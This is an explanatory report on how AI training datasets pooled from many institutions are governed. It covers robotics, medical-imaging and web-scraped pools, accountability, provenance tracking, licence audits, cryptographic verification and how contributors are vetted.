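# Trust and accountability in AI training datasets pooled from many institutions

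## What is a pooled training dataset, and who is in charge of it?

A pooled training dataset, or pool, is a collection of examples for training artificial intelligence (AI) models that one body has put together from the data of several independent contributors. Hospitals pool X-rays, robotics laboratories pool recordings of robot arms at work, and non-profit organisations gather text and pictures from millions of websites. Contributors usually pool data because it is scarce. Google DeepMind wrote in *Scaling up learning across many different robot types*, the 2023 post that launched a shared robotics dataset, that no single laboratory has the resources to collect enough robot data alone. Medical images are plentiful but scattered. In *Centralized Imaging Collaborations for AI Readiness*, Paul Kinahan put the number of US imaging procedures in 2023 at more than 607 million, across over 12,000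 centres, and noted that most medical images sit in isolated archives that serve local clinical needs.

Every pool involves three roles. A contributor is an institution or person whose data enter the pool, knowingly or not. A steward assembles, hosts and maintains the pool. A downstream developer trains a model on it. One organisation can fill several of these roles. For example, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, supplied recordings from Google's robots to the robotics pool just mentioned, hosts the files and trained the first models on them. Often other people also have a stake in a contributor's data but no say in running the pool, such as patients whose scans come from a hospital. A sub-dataset is the part of a pool that came from one contributor or one collection effort.

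### How training data shape a model

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn an input into an output. To set these numbers, the developer trains the model by feeding in an example, comparing the output with the recorded answer, adjusting every weight slightly to make that answer more probable, and repeating this an enormous number of times.

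The robot models that O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023), in *Open X-Embodiment*, trained on pooled data make a concrete case. The input is a camera image with a written instruction, for instance to move an apple near a cloth. The output is an action: seven numbers for the position, angle and grip of the robot's hand, and an eighth for whether to stop. O'Neill and colleagues divided the range of each number into 256 steps, so that choosing an action means picking one step out of 256, eight times over. Training then looks for the weights, written θ, that make this sum as small as possible:

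L(θ) = − Σ log p(recorded action | image, instruction; θ)

The sum runs over every recorded moment in the data. In a pool with K sub-datasets, it splits into K parts, L(θ) = L₁(θ) + L₂(θ) + … + L_K(θ), which all affect the same weights θ. A large sub-dataset affects the weights more than a small one unless the developer corrects for size. Training produces a single set of weights, and no part of it is marked as coming from a particular contributor.

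To measure one contributor's influence, O'Neill and colleagues had to retrain the model without that contributor's data. They gave a Google robot tasks whose objects and skills were missing from that robot's own data but present in Bridge, a sub-dataset from a different robot arm. A model with 55 billion parameters succeeded 27.3% of the time when its robot data came only from the Google robot, 75.8% with the pooled data, and 42.8% with the pooled data minus Bridge. Removing Bridge therefore eliminated about two thirds of the gain from pooling. O'Neill and colleagues were cautious about attributing the drop to the loss of Bridge's specific content, and removing Bridge also made the pool smaller, but the tasks came from Bridge and a drop of that size is hard to explain by the smaller volume alone. Testing another contributor's influence this way would require another large training run.

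Developers usually train a model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns general abilities, such as recognising objects or following a sentence, from a huge, broad dataset, often of web material. Fine-tuning continues the same process on a smaller, narrower dataset to adapt those abilities to a job. Another of O'Neill and colleagues' comparisons shows how much pretraining matters. A 5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on only the robot data scored 0% on the new-skills test, while the same design scored 48.7% when it started from weights pretrained on web data. A robot controller trained this way depends on two datasets, one from robotics laboratories and one from the web, and a fault in either can affect it.

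### Three ways of pooling

O'Neill and colleagues built the Open X-Embodiment dataset by converting 60 datasets, which 34 robotics laboratories had recorded for their own research, into one file format. It holds more than a million trajectories (step-by-step recordings of single attempts at a task) from 22 types of robot. The pool kept growing during the work, so the first models drew on only twelve sources and nine types of robot. For those models, O'Neill and colleagues chose one camera view per dataset and reduced every action to the same seven variables. But they left each laboratory's coordinate frame as it was, so the same seven values can produce very different motions on two robots.

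Each laboratory had already made most of the choices about content, such as which robot and tasks to use and where to put the camera, before the data was pooled. That leaves the steward to decide which datasets to admit. Google's enrolment form, *Open X-Embodiment Dataset Enrollment*, requires a dataset to be already open under a permissive commercial licence. Whoever fills in the form also confirms that their institution agreed, where its agreement was necessary, and that they followed the law in making the data. The files are in Google DeepMind's cloud storage, so Google DeepMind can take one down. Neither the *Open X-Embodiment* website nor the project's README file describes a way for a laboratory to withdraw its data. A user with a question can write to a group email address or file a report on the code-hosting site GitHub. To find out how a particular recording was made, the user has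 to ask the laboratory that made it, which a public spreadsheet helps to identify.

The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) came closer to following the order for building a shared repository described in *Data Lakes, Clouds, and Commons*, a review of platforms for sharing genomic data. The first step is to agree on rules for contributing, managing and using the data. The next is to create a common data model, and the data are added after that. MIDRC started in August 2020 as a response to COVID-19. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2020) announced that the National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering (NIBIB), part of the US National Institutes of Health, had funded it through a contract to Maryellen Giger at the University of Chicago. NIBIB told three professional bodies to lead the project together, namely RSNA, the American Association of Physicists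 in Medicine (AAPM) and the American College of Radiology (ACR).

MIDRC's division of labour is unusually explicit. Its 2023 competition entry, *Sharable curated, diverse medical images at scale*, names the principal investigators for each society and lists four standing subcommittees. ACR leads the subcommittee on data policy, RSNA the one on technical standards, and AAPM the one on data quality. The team behind Gen3, the software platform that holds the data, leads the one on search and the user portal. Each subcommittee has members from all the organisations.

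Hospitals contribute to MIDRC through ACR or RSNA. According to RSNA's *Medical Imaging Data Resource Center (MIDRC)*, a page for prospective contributors, the society developed selection criteria, sharing agreements and tools for de-identifying and transferring files. RSNA's own COVID-19 collection, RICORD, is now part of MIDRC. Each site contributing to RICORD must sign a submission agreement, and the site's ethics board decides whether the project needs review, according to RSNA's *RICORD FAQs*. By December 2022, MIDRC had 40 contributing sites in 23 US states. ACR also arranged for other research networks to send it more than 10,000 imaging studies to pass on to MIDRC, so a contributor to MIDRC can itself be a pool.

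The hospital, the society and MIDRC therefore decide jointly what goes in. The hospital offers data, the society selects from it, and MIDRC can accept a submission, reject it or send it back. Kinahan, one of MIDRC's principal investigators, reported that by 11 February 2025 MIDRC had taken in 567,397 imaging studies and released 189,997, with 377,400 pending. MIDRC also withholds about a fifth of its data from the public for testing finished algorithms, as *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* (2023) explains.

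The steward can easily remove data because it controls the platform, but a patient would find it hard to request removal. Whitney, Baccile and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstration of Interoperability Between MIDRC and N3C*, tried to link MIDRC's images to the same patients' clinical records in another federal collection. MIDRC strips identities on arrival and shifts all dates by a random amount, so they needed an "honest broker", a third party trusted to match the two sets of identifiers. Of the 236 patients who met the first criteria, 117 were left after the team compared time intervals and dropped ambiguous matches. The same protections would make it hard for a patient to find her own chest X-ray in the open collection. The hospital is easier to trace because the submission agreement allows RSNA to name the site that generated the data. The site also acknowledges in the agreement that the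 US government may have rights in the data.

LAION and Common Crawl pool the work of people who did not submit it. Common Crawl, a US non-profit, uses software to copy billions of web pages and publishes the copies for anyone to use. LAION, a German non-profit, searched those copies for images with captions and published the result in 2022 as LAION-5B. LAION (2023) described the dataset as more than 5.85 billion entries that contain links to content on the public web but no images. Developers who use the dataset download the images from the linked sites.

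The contributors here are photographers, shops, newspapers and private people with a web page, who chose to publish for readers rather than to contribute to a dataset. Common Crawl's staff decide how their software chooses pages. LAION used automatic filters to decide which entries to keep, since no other method works at this scale. A person checking one entry per second without a break would need about 185 years. A web author can delete a picture, which breaks the link, or put a short file on the site to tell Common Crawl's software to stay away in future. LAION can delete the entry. None of these steps removes a copy that a developer has already made.

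It is less obvious whom to ask for an explanation. LAION can explain its filters. It did so in that notice, when it took all its datasets offline after press reports that Stanford researchers had found links to suspected child sexual abuse images. Neither LAION nor Common Crawl can explain why a given picture exists or whether the people in it agreed.

### Accountable to whom?

Accountability, as scholars of government use the term, requires more than having someone to write to. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens included informal consequences, such as damaging publicity, as well as formal penalties. A steward that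 publishes thorough documentation is transparent, but under this definition it is unaccountable if nobody has the standing to question it or the means to act on the answer.

The test assumes that one can identify the actor, which can be difficult. In a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials, the American political theorist Dennis Thompson explained that so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the outcome. He called this the problem of many hands. He preferred to ask what each person contributed, what they knew and what they were free to do. He rejected simply blaming whoever is at the top, because that ignores how little that person may have known or controlled, and blaming the whole group, because then no one in particular has to answer.

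Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Teams write software, companies combine modules that other companies wrote, and an error may arise only when two parts that work correctly on their own are combined. Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, after failures involving its programmers, its manufacturer and the clinics that used it. She also named other barriers to accountability: developers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and firms claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it.

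Pooled datasets are a hard case of Nissenbaum's problem. When a program is faulty, an investigator can look for the module at fault and may be able to identify who wrote it. A trained model's weights can't be traced to individual sub-datasets in this way, because every sub-dataset has affected all of them. The table applies Bovens's definition to each steward.

| Pool | Who would have to explain | To which forum | Possible consequences |
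|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | Google DeepMind for the pool, each laboratory for its own recordings | Users and fellow researchers, by email or public issue reports | Criticism, loss of users |
| MIDRC | The University of Chicago and the named investigators of the three societies | NIBIB, as the funder | Loss of the contract or its renewal |
| LAION-5B | LAION | Data protection authorities, outside researchers, the press | Orders to delete data, fines, bad publicity |
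| Common Crawl | Common Crawl | Website owners, the press, the courts | Sites that block its software, lawsuits, bad publicity |

MIDRC comes closest to meeting the definition, because its funder is a forum that can withhold money. G2Xchange's *NIBIB Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center* (2026) summarises a May 2026 notice in which the funder, the National Institutes of Health, asked which organisations could support MIDRC's operations. The notice was market research and showed no sign of displeasure, but a steward whose funder surveys the market has a reason to give good answers. MIDRC is weaker on what it reports to the forum. Its progress update of December 2022 gave the growth in imaging studies, users and publications since June, the number of contributing sites and the share of data in a standard vocabulary, but no count of errors found or corrected. A funder that judges by such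 figures will reward growth. Patients and downstream developers, who would suffer most from a bad record, are not parties to the contract.

For Open X-Embodiment, the obligation to explain is mostly a matter of good will. Google DeepMind (2023) released the software and materials "AS IS", without warranties, and stated that the release "is not an official Google product". This combination of a copyright notice and a disclaimer is close to what Nissenbaum had in mind. Open data need less accountability than closed data for faults that a careful reader can see, because anyone may inspect the recordings, correct them and publish a better version, and a laboratory with careless data risks its reputation among people whose opinion it values. Openness helps less with a fault that appears only when sub-datasets are combined in training. The laboratory can truthfully say that its recordings served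 their original purpose, the steward that it only converted files, and the developer that it used a respected public resource. The paper that introduced the dataset has more than 200 authors, and it would be difficult to say which of them should answer for such a fault.

LAION's forum came from outside the organization. The Stanford researchers had no formal authority over LAION, but their findings and the press coverage were enough to make it withdraw its datasets. LAION also reported a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, a regulator that can order deletion and impose fines. So there was an explanation, a forum and a consequence, all within days. But the regulator's remit is personal data, and a web author with a different complaint, such as a wrong caption, could not have expected the same speed. LAION's notice also contains a small instance of many hands. LAION correctly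 pointed out that its entries came from Common Crawl and that it offered only links, and with each point it placed part of the responsibility on others.

### What users take on trust

Few downstream developers can check a pool themselves, so most rely on the steward and the contributors for four separate things. A good reason to trust them on one of these is seldom a reason to trust them on another.

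One is that the data come from where the steward says they do. Kinahan listed "Frankenstein data sets" among the reasons AI had gone wrong in medical imaging. These are stitched together from several unknown sources, with wrong labels and no way to trace a record back. They can contain the same image in both the training and test data, so the model gets credit for recognising an image it has already seen. MIDRC guards against a form of this by giving each patient a code and keeping all of that patient's images together in either the public or the withheld data, but the codes are only as accurate as the hospitals' own records.

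A record can have a clear origin and still be one that nobody had permission to share. The three pools differ in their basis for sharing data. MIDRC has agreements that institutions signed. Open X-Embodiment has a public licence and a confirmation from whoever completed the form, who may not know what their university's lawyers would think. No one asked the web authors for permission for LAION-5B, so a developer has to rely on an interpretation of the law.

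Developers also assume that the content is sound. A chest X-ray can be labeled with the wrong diagnosis even if it came from the hospital the steward names, under a signed agreement. Whether content is sound also depends on how it is used. A robot recording with an odd camera angle was no problem for the laboratory that made it, which had only one camera, but it may cause errors in a model trained on 60 such datasets together.

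The last assumption is that someone will repair faults when they come to light, which depends more on people and money than on the data. Kinahan ended his slides by noting that curation takes resources and that any way of sharing images has to be sustainable. MIDRC has staff under federal contract for this. Open X-Embodiment's position is less certain. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed 55 open issues and four contributors for the project's code, and showed no change to it in more than a year. These figures cover the code rather than the data, and the code may have gone unchanged because it works. Still, a laboratory that found a mistake in its recordings would be reporting it to a very small team.

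## Can a user find out where a record came from and on what terms?

Users can usually find out only part of a record's origin and terms. A downstream developer can often name the sub-dataset a record came from, and sometimes its original source. The terms of use are much harder to establish, and the licence label on a hosting site is a poor guide to them. Provenance documentation would settle both the origin and the terms. Data Foundation's *Data Provenance in AI* (2025) defines provenance as covering where a dataset came from, how people changed it, who has owned it, who may access it and how they use it.

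### What a provenance record has to hold

The common vocabulary comes from PROV, a model from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body. In PROV, an entity is a piece of data in a particular state, an activity is a process that uses one entity and generates another, and an agent is the person, organisation or program responsible. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) applies PROV to clinical notes. One version of the notes is an entity, a de-identification run is an activity, and the team member responsible for the run is an agent. A reader can follow the links between them to trace a released file back to the hospital system it came from.

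Imanov and colleagues also listed the minimum to record at each step. For extraction, this is the source system, the query, the time, the filters and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the output file. For de-identification, it includes the version of the method and the share of records that people checked by hand. Labelling requires the version of the guidelines, the annotators, the rule for settling disagreements and a measure of reliability. A release requires the licence, the documentation, signed checksums and a policy for retiring the data. They demonstrated the scheme on 498,000 synthetic notes, so it is still unclear whether a busy hospital would fill in all these fields.

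Robot recordings need different fields. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) lists the sensor configuration, sensor synchronisation, the task and the robot's physical form, and warns that recordings without them become difficult to reuse. Users of Open X-Embodiment, for example, also need to know each recording's coordinate frame, because the dataset left the frames unaligned and users can't tell them from the numbers. *Replicable Simulation-Based Robot Validation through Provenance* (2026) reports no known earlier study that built provenance into robotic datasets. It adds that some facts are easy to miss, such as default settings that nobody wrote down or values that are available only while the robot starts up. Software therefore has to collect them at the time.

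Provenance information can describe the whole pool, a sub-dataset, a single record or a token (a word or part of a word, the unit in which language models process text). A developer can use information about the whole pool to find out whom to contact, and information about each sub-dataset to compare the laboratories' licences. Finding one author's paragraphs requires provenance for each record, and finding them again in a language model's training files requires provenance for the tokens.

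### How a record loses its history

Wikipedia keeps a revision history that shows who made each edit, and it publishes its text under a share-alike licence, which requires anyone who adapts the text to credit the source and release the result on the same terms. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how Wikipedia text was used in SQuAD, a dataset for training reading comprehension. SQuAD's makers took excerpts from 539 articles and hired online workers to write more than 100,000 questions about them. One question, about a paragraph on rain, was what causes precipitation to fall, with "gravity" as the answer. That record has two sets of authors, and Wikipedia's revision history covers only the people who wrote the paragraph.

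Someone may then convert the question into an instruction for a larger collection, such as the Flan Collection, which combines 450 datasets. Mahari and colleagues found that developers who train on hundreds of datasets commonly cite only the collection or nothing. This weakens the link to the original source, even though nobody has hidden anything.

Filtering and rewriting make a record's source even harder to trace. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, studied datasets of mostly mathematical problems used to train models by rewarding them when a program confirms their answers. Developers had filtered, reworded and recombined the same problems many times, for example by turning multiple-choice questions into open ones. To recover the history, Huang and colleagues went through the datasets in date order and hashed every problem to find exact copies.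 For the rest, they used software to look for problems with a similar meaning and checked the matches by hand. When too many problems remained unmatched, they searched for missing sources and started again.

They traced more than 99.7% of 1.45 million items to 20 original sources and found 36,148 items that closely matched questions in the tests developers use to grade such models. Lost origins can evidently be recovered when the sources are few and well known, but the tracing took a lot of manual inspection, and tracing private photographs from millions of websites would be much harder. Knowing which competition a problem came from also doesn't show whether anyone had permission to copy it.

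Next, someone relabels the collection by uploading it to a hosting site and declaring a licence for it, often leaving out some of the original licence information, as MIT News reported. Finally, a developer turns the text into tokens, which are stored as numbers, and packs them into binary files. Xue (2026) notes in *OriginBlame* that standard tools for this step keep the boundaries between documents but discard the authors' names.

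Medical pools deliberately remove part of a record's history. MIDRC strips identities and shifts dates to protect patients, so any fuller record has to stay with the hospital or a trusted third party.

### What the licence audits found

The Data Provenance Initiative is a group of volunteer researchers who work with legal experts. Its first audit covered 1,858 text datasets for fine-tuning in 44 collections. Mahari and colleagues first reported the audit, and Longpre, Mahari and Chen (2024) later published a journal version, *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI*.

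For each dataset, an annotator gathered every licence reported in the paper, in the collection, on GitHub, on Hugging Face (the main host for AI models and datasets) and on Papers with Code, an index of research. The annotator then looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data specifically, since a licence for the accompanying code does not count. The annotator identified the type of licence and classified it by whether it allows commercial use, requires credit and requires share-alike terms. If a dataset had several licences, the annotator used the strictest one. The annotator also noted other facts that a company's lawyers might want, such as the original source and the creator's identity.

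The hosting sites gave no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. Tracing cut that share to about 30%. Mahari and colleagues also found that GitHub labelled 29% of the datasets too permissively, Hugging Face 27% and Papers with Code 16%. These three percentages count a blank label as too permissive if the dataset's real licence was restrictive.

Developers also cannot assume that a label allowing commercial use is correct. Of the 462 such labels on Hugging Face, the annotators confirmed 176, found no licence for 164 and found non-commercial or academic-only terms for the other 122. On GitHub, they confirmed 349 of 519. Mahari and colleagues say the problem arose because uploaders often mistook the licence on a project's code for the licence on its data.

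The annotators recorded the licences that creators declared but did not check whether the creators had the right to declare them. They also classed OpenAI's terms of use, which made up about 12% of the recorded licences, as non-commercial. Those terms are a contract and may not bind someone who only downloads the data.

*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared the licences of 3,916 datasets with the terms of their sources. Measured by volume, 21% of the text, 26% of the speech and 33% of the video had a non-commercial licence. But 99.8% of the text, 78% of the speech and 99% of the video had a non-commercial restriction on at least one source. For speech and video the source was often YouTube, whose terms forbid outsiders to crawl it. The measure is strict, since one restricted source is enough for a dataset to count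 as restricted, and Longpre and colleagues left open whether such terms are enforceable. Even so, a user who reads only the dataset's licence will miss most of the restrictions.

Two audits from 2026 followed licence labels downstream. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined permissive licences such as MIT and Apache-2.0, which allow almost any use as long as copies include the licence text and the copyright notice. Of 1,015 datasets with a permissive label, 96.5% lacked the full licence text, and only 23 had both the text and a notice. Anthropic's hh-rlhf, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, had no full licence text, while the OpenAssistant project's oasst1 had the text but named no rights holder. A missing file is less serious than a wrong label, because the creator's intention is usually clear. The bigger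 obstacle to tracing is that only 7.1% of the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face declared any training dataset, so someone who starts from a model usually can't trace the data at all.

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, July 2026) traced 232,270 chains, each leading from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one link had no declared licence. Where every link had a licence, permissive labels carried through to the application in 95.1% of cases, and share-alike labels in 4.7% (739 of 15,678). For example, a user of the language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which is included in 1,656 applications, sees an Apache-2.0 label. Of the model's 21 declared training datasets, nine have no licence and three have share-alike terms.

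Jewitt and colleagues call this "license laundering". The charge holds only if duties attached to data pass to a model trained on them, which Mahari and colleagues regard as legally unsettled. Permissive labels would also be common without any laundering, because so many software developers choose them anyway. Even so, users still can't learn the terms on the data from the label on the model.

Robotics has the same problem. *RoboJev* (2026) presents an open model that judges from camera images whether a robot has succeeded at its task. The paper lists its data licences carefully, but it gives only "source-specific terms" for Open X-Embodiment, and the copies of three other datasets came with no explicit licence. It describes the licence chain for its training data as incomplete.

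### Which uses remain open in a mixed pool?

Suppose a pool has four sub-datasets of equal size, each with different terms. Three use Creative Commons licences, a standard set of licences for creative works and data.

| Sub-dataset | Non-commercial research | Training a commercial model | Publishing an edited, merged pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: attribution (CC BY) | Yes, with credit | Yes, with credit | Yes, with credit |
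| B: share-alike (CC BY-SA) | Yes, with credit | Yes, though it is unsettled whether the model must carry the same licence | Only under the same licence |
| C: non-commercial (CC BY-NC) | Yes, with credit | No | Only for non-commercial use |
| D: no licence found | Needs permission or a legal exception | Needs permission or a legal exception | Needs permission or a legal exception |

A university group can use A, B and C, but a company can use only A and B, which make up half the pool. Nobody can merge B and C into one edited dataset and publish it, because B's licence requires the result to allow commercial use and C's forbids it. The steward can still publish the sub-datasets side by side, each under its own licence.

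The company can safely use A and B only if the pool states the licence of each sub-dataset. If the pool has a single label, the strictest terms have to govern all of it, and the company must either give up A and B or risk using C and D. In practice, Longpre and colleagues found large amounts of commercially usable text in collections that gave no clear way to separate it from the rest.

Experts disagree about what a missing licence means. Mahari and colleagues argue that a creator who attached no licence imposed no conditions, so a developer can often treat the data as open, depending on the country and how much risk the developer will accept. Jewitt and colleagues take a missing licence to mean that the creator keeps all rights. The stricter reading is safer for a steward, since under copyright law a user needs permission or an exception, and a missing licence provides neither.

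The table also takes every tag to be correct. If each of n tags is right with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all of them are right is pⁿ. For a pool of 60 sub-datasets, the size of Open X-Embodiment:

0.9⁶⁰ ≈ 0.002, or about 0.2%

0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55, or about 55%

At 90% accuracy, the steward should expect six of the 60 tags to be wrong. A developer who uses only twelve of the sub-datasets, the number the first Open X-Embodiment models were trained on, has a 28% chance that all twelve tags are right. The steward could be 95% sure that all 60 tags are right only if accuracy were above 99.9%.

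The weakest assumption here is that errors in the tags are independent. If a single misunderstanding caused every error, the tags would all be right together 90% of the time, and real pools fall somewhere between these two cases. Errors do seem to cluster. In the July audit by Jewitt and colleagues, a tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model with a definite licence was trained on unlicensed data. A steward with little time should therefore check the most widely reused sources first.

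Checking all 60 datasets is also feasible. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do Not Trust Licenses You See* that nobody can judge a dataset's legal risk from its licence alone, and that tracing its whole history by hand is too much work for lawyers at scale. Sohn (2025), writing for their employer, LG AI Research, reported that a human reviewer needs more than 2,400 seconds per dataset and the company's AI agent about 53. At those rates, 60 datasets would take a reviewer just over 40 hours and the agent about 53 minutes. Even the manual check would take only about one working week, which is reasonable for a pool that many laboratories will use.

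### Datasheets and machine-readable formats

A datasheet is a document in which a dataset's creators answer standard questions about its purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. It is good for explaining choices that don't fit in a database field, such as why a laboratory discarded failed attempts. But people write each datasheet by hand in prose, so a developer who combines hundreds of datasets can't easily merge their datasheets. Mahari and colleagues therefore built a tool that generates a "Data Provenance Card", a structured list of sources, licences and creators that developers can search and join to other cards.

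Croissant applies the same idea more widely. *Croissant* (2024) introduced it as a shared format for describing a dataset's attributes, files and structure, so that training software can load the data directly. The Open Data Institute (ODI) counts more than 400,000 datasets with Croissant descriptions. MLCommons (2026), the consortium behind the format, added machine-readable provenance in version 1.1, using PROV to describe the history of a dataset, a file or an individual record. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* also supports conditions of use written in ODRL, a W3C language for machine-readable permissions and prohibitions.

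With these additions, a program could go through a pool and drop every record marked non-commercial, but it would rely on whatever the contributor entered. A Croissant file with the wrong licence is still valid, and software will act on the error faster than a person would.

### Signatures and transparency logs

Digital signatures let users detect tampering. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a fingerprint of 64 characters, and changing one letter in the file produces a completely different fingerprint. To sign a file, a contributor combines its fingerprint with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since.

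A signature shows who supplied a file, provided the key belongs to that person, and that the file is unchanged. It does not show that the content is true or that the supplier obtained it lawfully. If a hospital signs a chest X-ray with the wrong diagnosis, the signature is still valid. A signature on Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, would also have been valid. Jewitt and colleagues recount that the dataset circulated labelled with an MIT license.

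A transparency log is a public list that an operator can add to, but nobody can change its earlier entries unnoticed. Web browsers rely on such logs to help catch fraudulent website certificates. The log usually stores its entries in a Merkle tree, which hashes them in pairs, then hashes the pairs of hashes, and so on up to a single root. Anyone who kept an old root can detect changes to the entries it covers. The steward can also prove that one recording belongs to a pool of a million by supplying only about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. A log would stop the steward from quietly replacing a file or giving different users different versions under the same name, as long as someone outside compares the roots. It does not protect against a bad record that was in the pool from the start.

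### Tracking authors down to the token

OriginBlame, software that Xue introduced in July 2026, is designed to keep authors' names attached to their records all the way into the training files. It maintains three linked lists: the authors; the source sections, with their licence, year and authors; and a hash of every finished record, linked to the sections it came from. A developer adds one command where the pipeline saves a record. To look up a record, the software hashes it and follows the links back to the names. A separate index lists how many tokens each document produced, in order, so adding up the preceding counts gives a document's position in the packed file.

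Xue tested OriginBlame on 219,555 pages of Chinese Wikipedia with 482,543 contributors. In a sample of 10,000 records, it linked 99 to one minor contributor. With provenance only for the dataset as a whole, a steward looking for that person's work would have to treat all 10,000 records as possible matches, about 101 times as many as OriginBlame found. Tracking individual records made little difference for the most active contributor, a bot that contributed to 7,953 records. On the Wikipedia data, OriginBlame slowed two data-processing tools, Hugging Face Datasets by 1.3% to 4.0% and Datatrove by 2.1% to 19.0%. On Linux source code, it slowed Datatrove by up to 41%.

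Editing a record changes its hash and breaks the link. OriginBlame then looks for an old record with a similar meaning and copies its history. Xue tested this by editing, deleting and adding some of the lines in a dataset. Between 85% and 87% of lines still matched by their hash, and the search by meaning linked another 10% to 13%, for a total of 96% to 98%. That total may overstate how well this works, because in the largest test about 5% of the 100,000 lines were meant to be new, yet the software left only 1,827 unmatched. If the new lines were in fact new, the software gave many of them the history of some other record.

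Xue states five limits of OriginBlame. Users can't add provenance to an existing dataset, so the tool won't work on LAION-5B as it stands. It has a ready-made reader only for Wikipedia's file format. It links the raw source directly to the final output and skips the steps in between, which is a drawback for a pool made from other pools. Users must rebuild the index when the data change. The fifth limit is that Xue ran the experiment in making a model forget an author's records only once, on one model. OriginBlame also copies authors' names from the source without verifying them, so any false name carries over. Xue warns that someone could use the names and email addresses it stores to target contributors.

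A user may also want to trace a model's output back to its training data. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a way to do this for code by retrieving similar passages from the training data. The method works only if the developer has disclosed the data and each passage is labelled with its author and licence.

### Proving what a model was trained on

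Even if a pool has good records, a user must trust the developer's claim that a model was trained only on that pool. Cryptographers are trying to replace this trust with zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes such a proof for fine-tuning. The developer first commits to the data by publishing a root hash that covers the data, its sources, its licences and any quotas on its use. Changing the data later would change the hash. For every training step, the developer then proves that the examples came from the committed data and that the weights changed according to the declared rule. Software combines these proofs into one certificate of 4 to 6 megabytes, which anyone can check in under 200 milliseconds. Producing it took 16.8 to 31.2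 seconds per training step, even though the method adjusts only a small set of added weights. A run of 10,000 steps would need roughly two to three and a half days of extra computation if the steps go one after another.

Other designs prove less but require less computation. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a model's response to an authorised dataset, with proofs that take less than a second to generate. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider proofs of full training too computationally demanding for large language models. They instead prove how well a fixed model scores on text that an auditor specifies, which took 131 seconds for the operations they covered in a model with 13 billion parameters. This lets an auditor check a claim about performance, but not which data produced the weights.

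A training proof does not detect errors in the underlying records. If six of 60 licence tags are wrong, the commitment preserves all six errors and the proof still passes. Akgül and colleagues acknowledge this: "Verification of training is hollow without credible claims about the data." Their proof also starts from a public model that someone else has already trained. For a robot controller like those in the Open X-Embodiment work, it could cover the recordings from the laboratories but not the web data from the first stage of training.

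## Who may contribute, and how are contributions checked?

A steward can vet the contributor, check the contribution, or do both. Vetting covers the contributor's identity, competence and legal authority to share the data, while an intake check tests the data. Passing one is little evidence of passing the other, since an excellent hospital can file a scan under the wrong patient and an anonymous hobbyist can upload a flawless robot recording. Medical pools usually vet contributors and check their data. Open robotics collections admit almost anyone, and the developers who later train on the data do most of the checking.

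### Conditions for joining a medical pool

MAGIC, a repository of brain scans and clinical records from stroke patients, has unusually explicit conditions for contributing. Seven European stroke centres founded it in 2024, planning to start with about 2,500 patients and grow to 10,000. *The Multicentre Acute ischemic stroke imaGIng and Clinical data (MAGIC) repository* (Baazaoui, Engelter and colleagues, 2025) lists the requirements for each centre. The centre must already belong to EVA-TRISP, a European registry of stroke treatments, which establishes its identity. To show competence, it must treat patients according to current guidelines and document any departures, assess how well patients function after three months, and supply complete data on 300 to 500 of them. To have legal authority to share data, it must obtain approval or a waiver from its ethics committee and sign a data transfer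 agreement.

A centre must also keep a registry of consecutive patients and look systematically for missing cases, because nobody could tell from the submitted files alone that some had been left out. If a centre sent only the files of patients who recovered well, the collection would be misleading even if every file were correct.

The legal basis for contributing data differed by country. The Swiss ethics committees first involved decided that the project fell outside Switzerland's Human Research Act and issued a waiver. The Amsterdam centre had to renew the approval for its stroke registry before it could send any data. The centres share data only from patients who did not refuse the use of their routine records.

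The hospital in Zurich drafted the transfer agreement, and all the centres negotiated and signed it. It limits the data to academic use by the signatories, forbids attempts to re-identify patients, and requires a local data governance board to approve each release for a project.

MIDRC vets hospitals less directly, through RSNA and ACR. At The Cancer Imaging Archive (TCIA), an older US collection, an advisory group with members from several parts of the National Cancer Institute must approve each proposed dataset before the contributor can submit any files.

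### Removing identities

De-identification usually starts at the hospital, because the hospital remains legally responsible for its patients' privacy even where the law exempts the publisher of the data. *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* (Clunie, Prior and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to comply with US privacy law. The hospital can remove 18 listed types of identifier, or an expert can show statistically that the risk of re-identification is low. Most US software takes the first approach.

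Medical images normally come as DICOM files, which combine the picture with a header of data fields such as the patient's name and the date of the scan. The DICOM standard includes a table that lists every field that might hold an identifier and how to handle it. Software can clean those fields automatically, but it will miss a name or date that is part of the picture itself.

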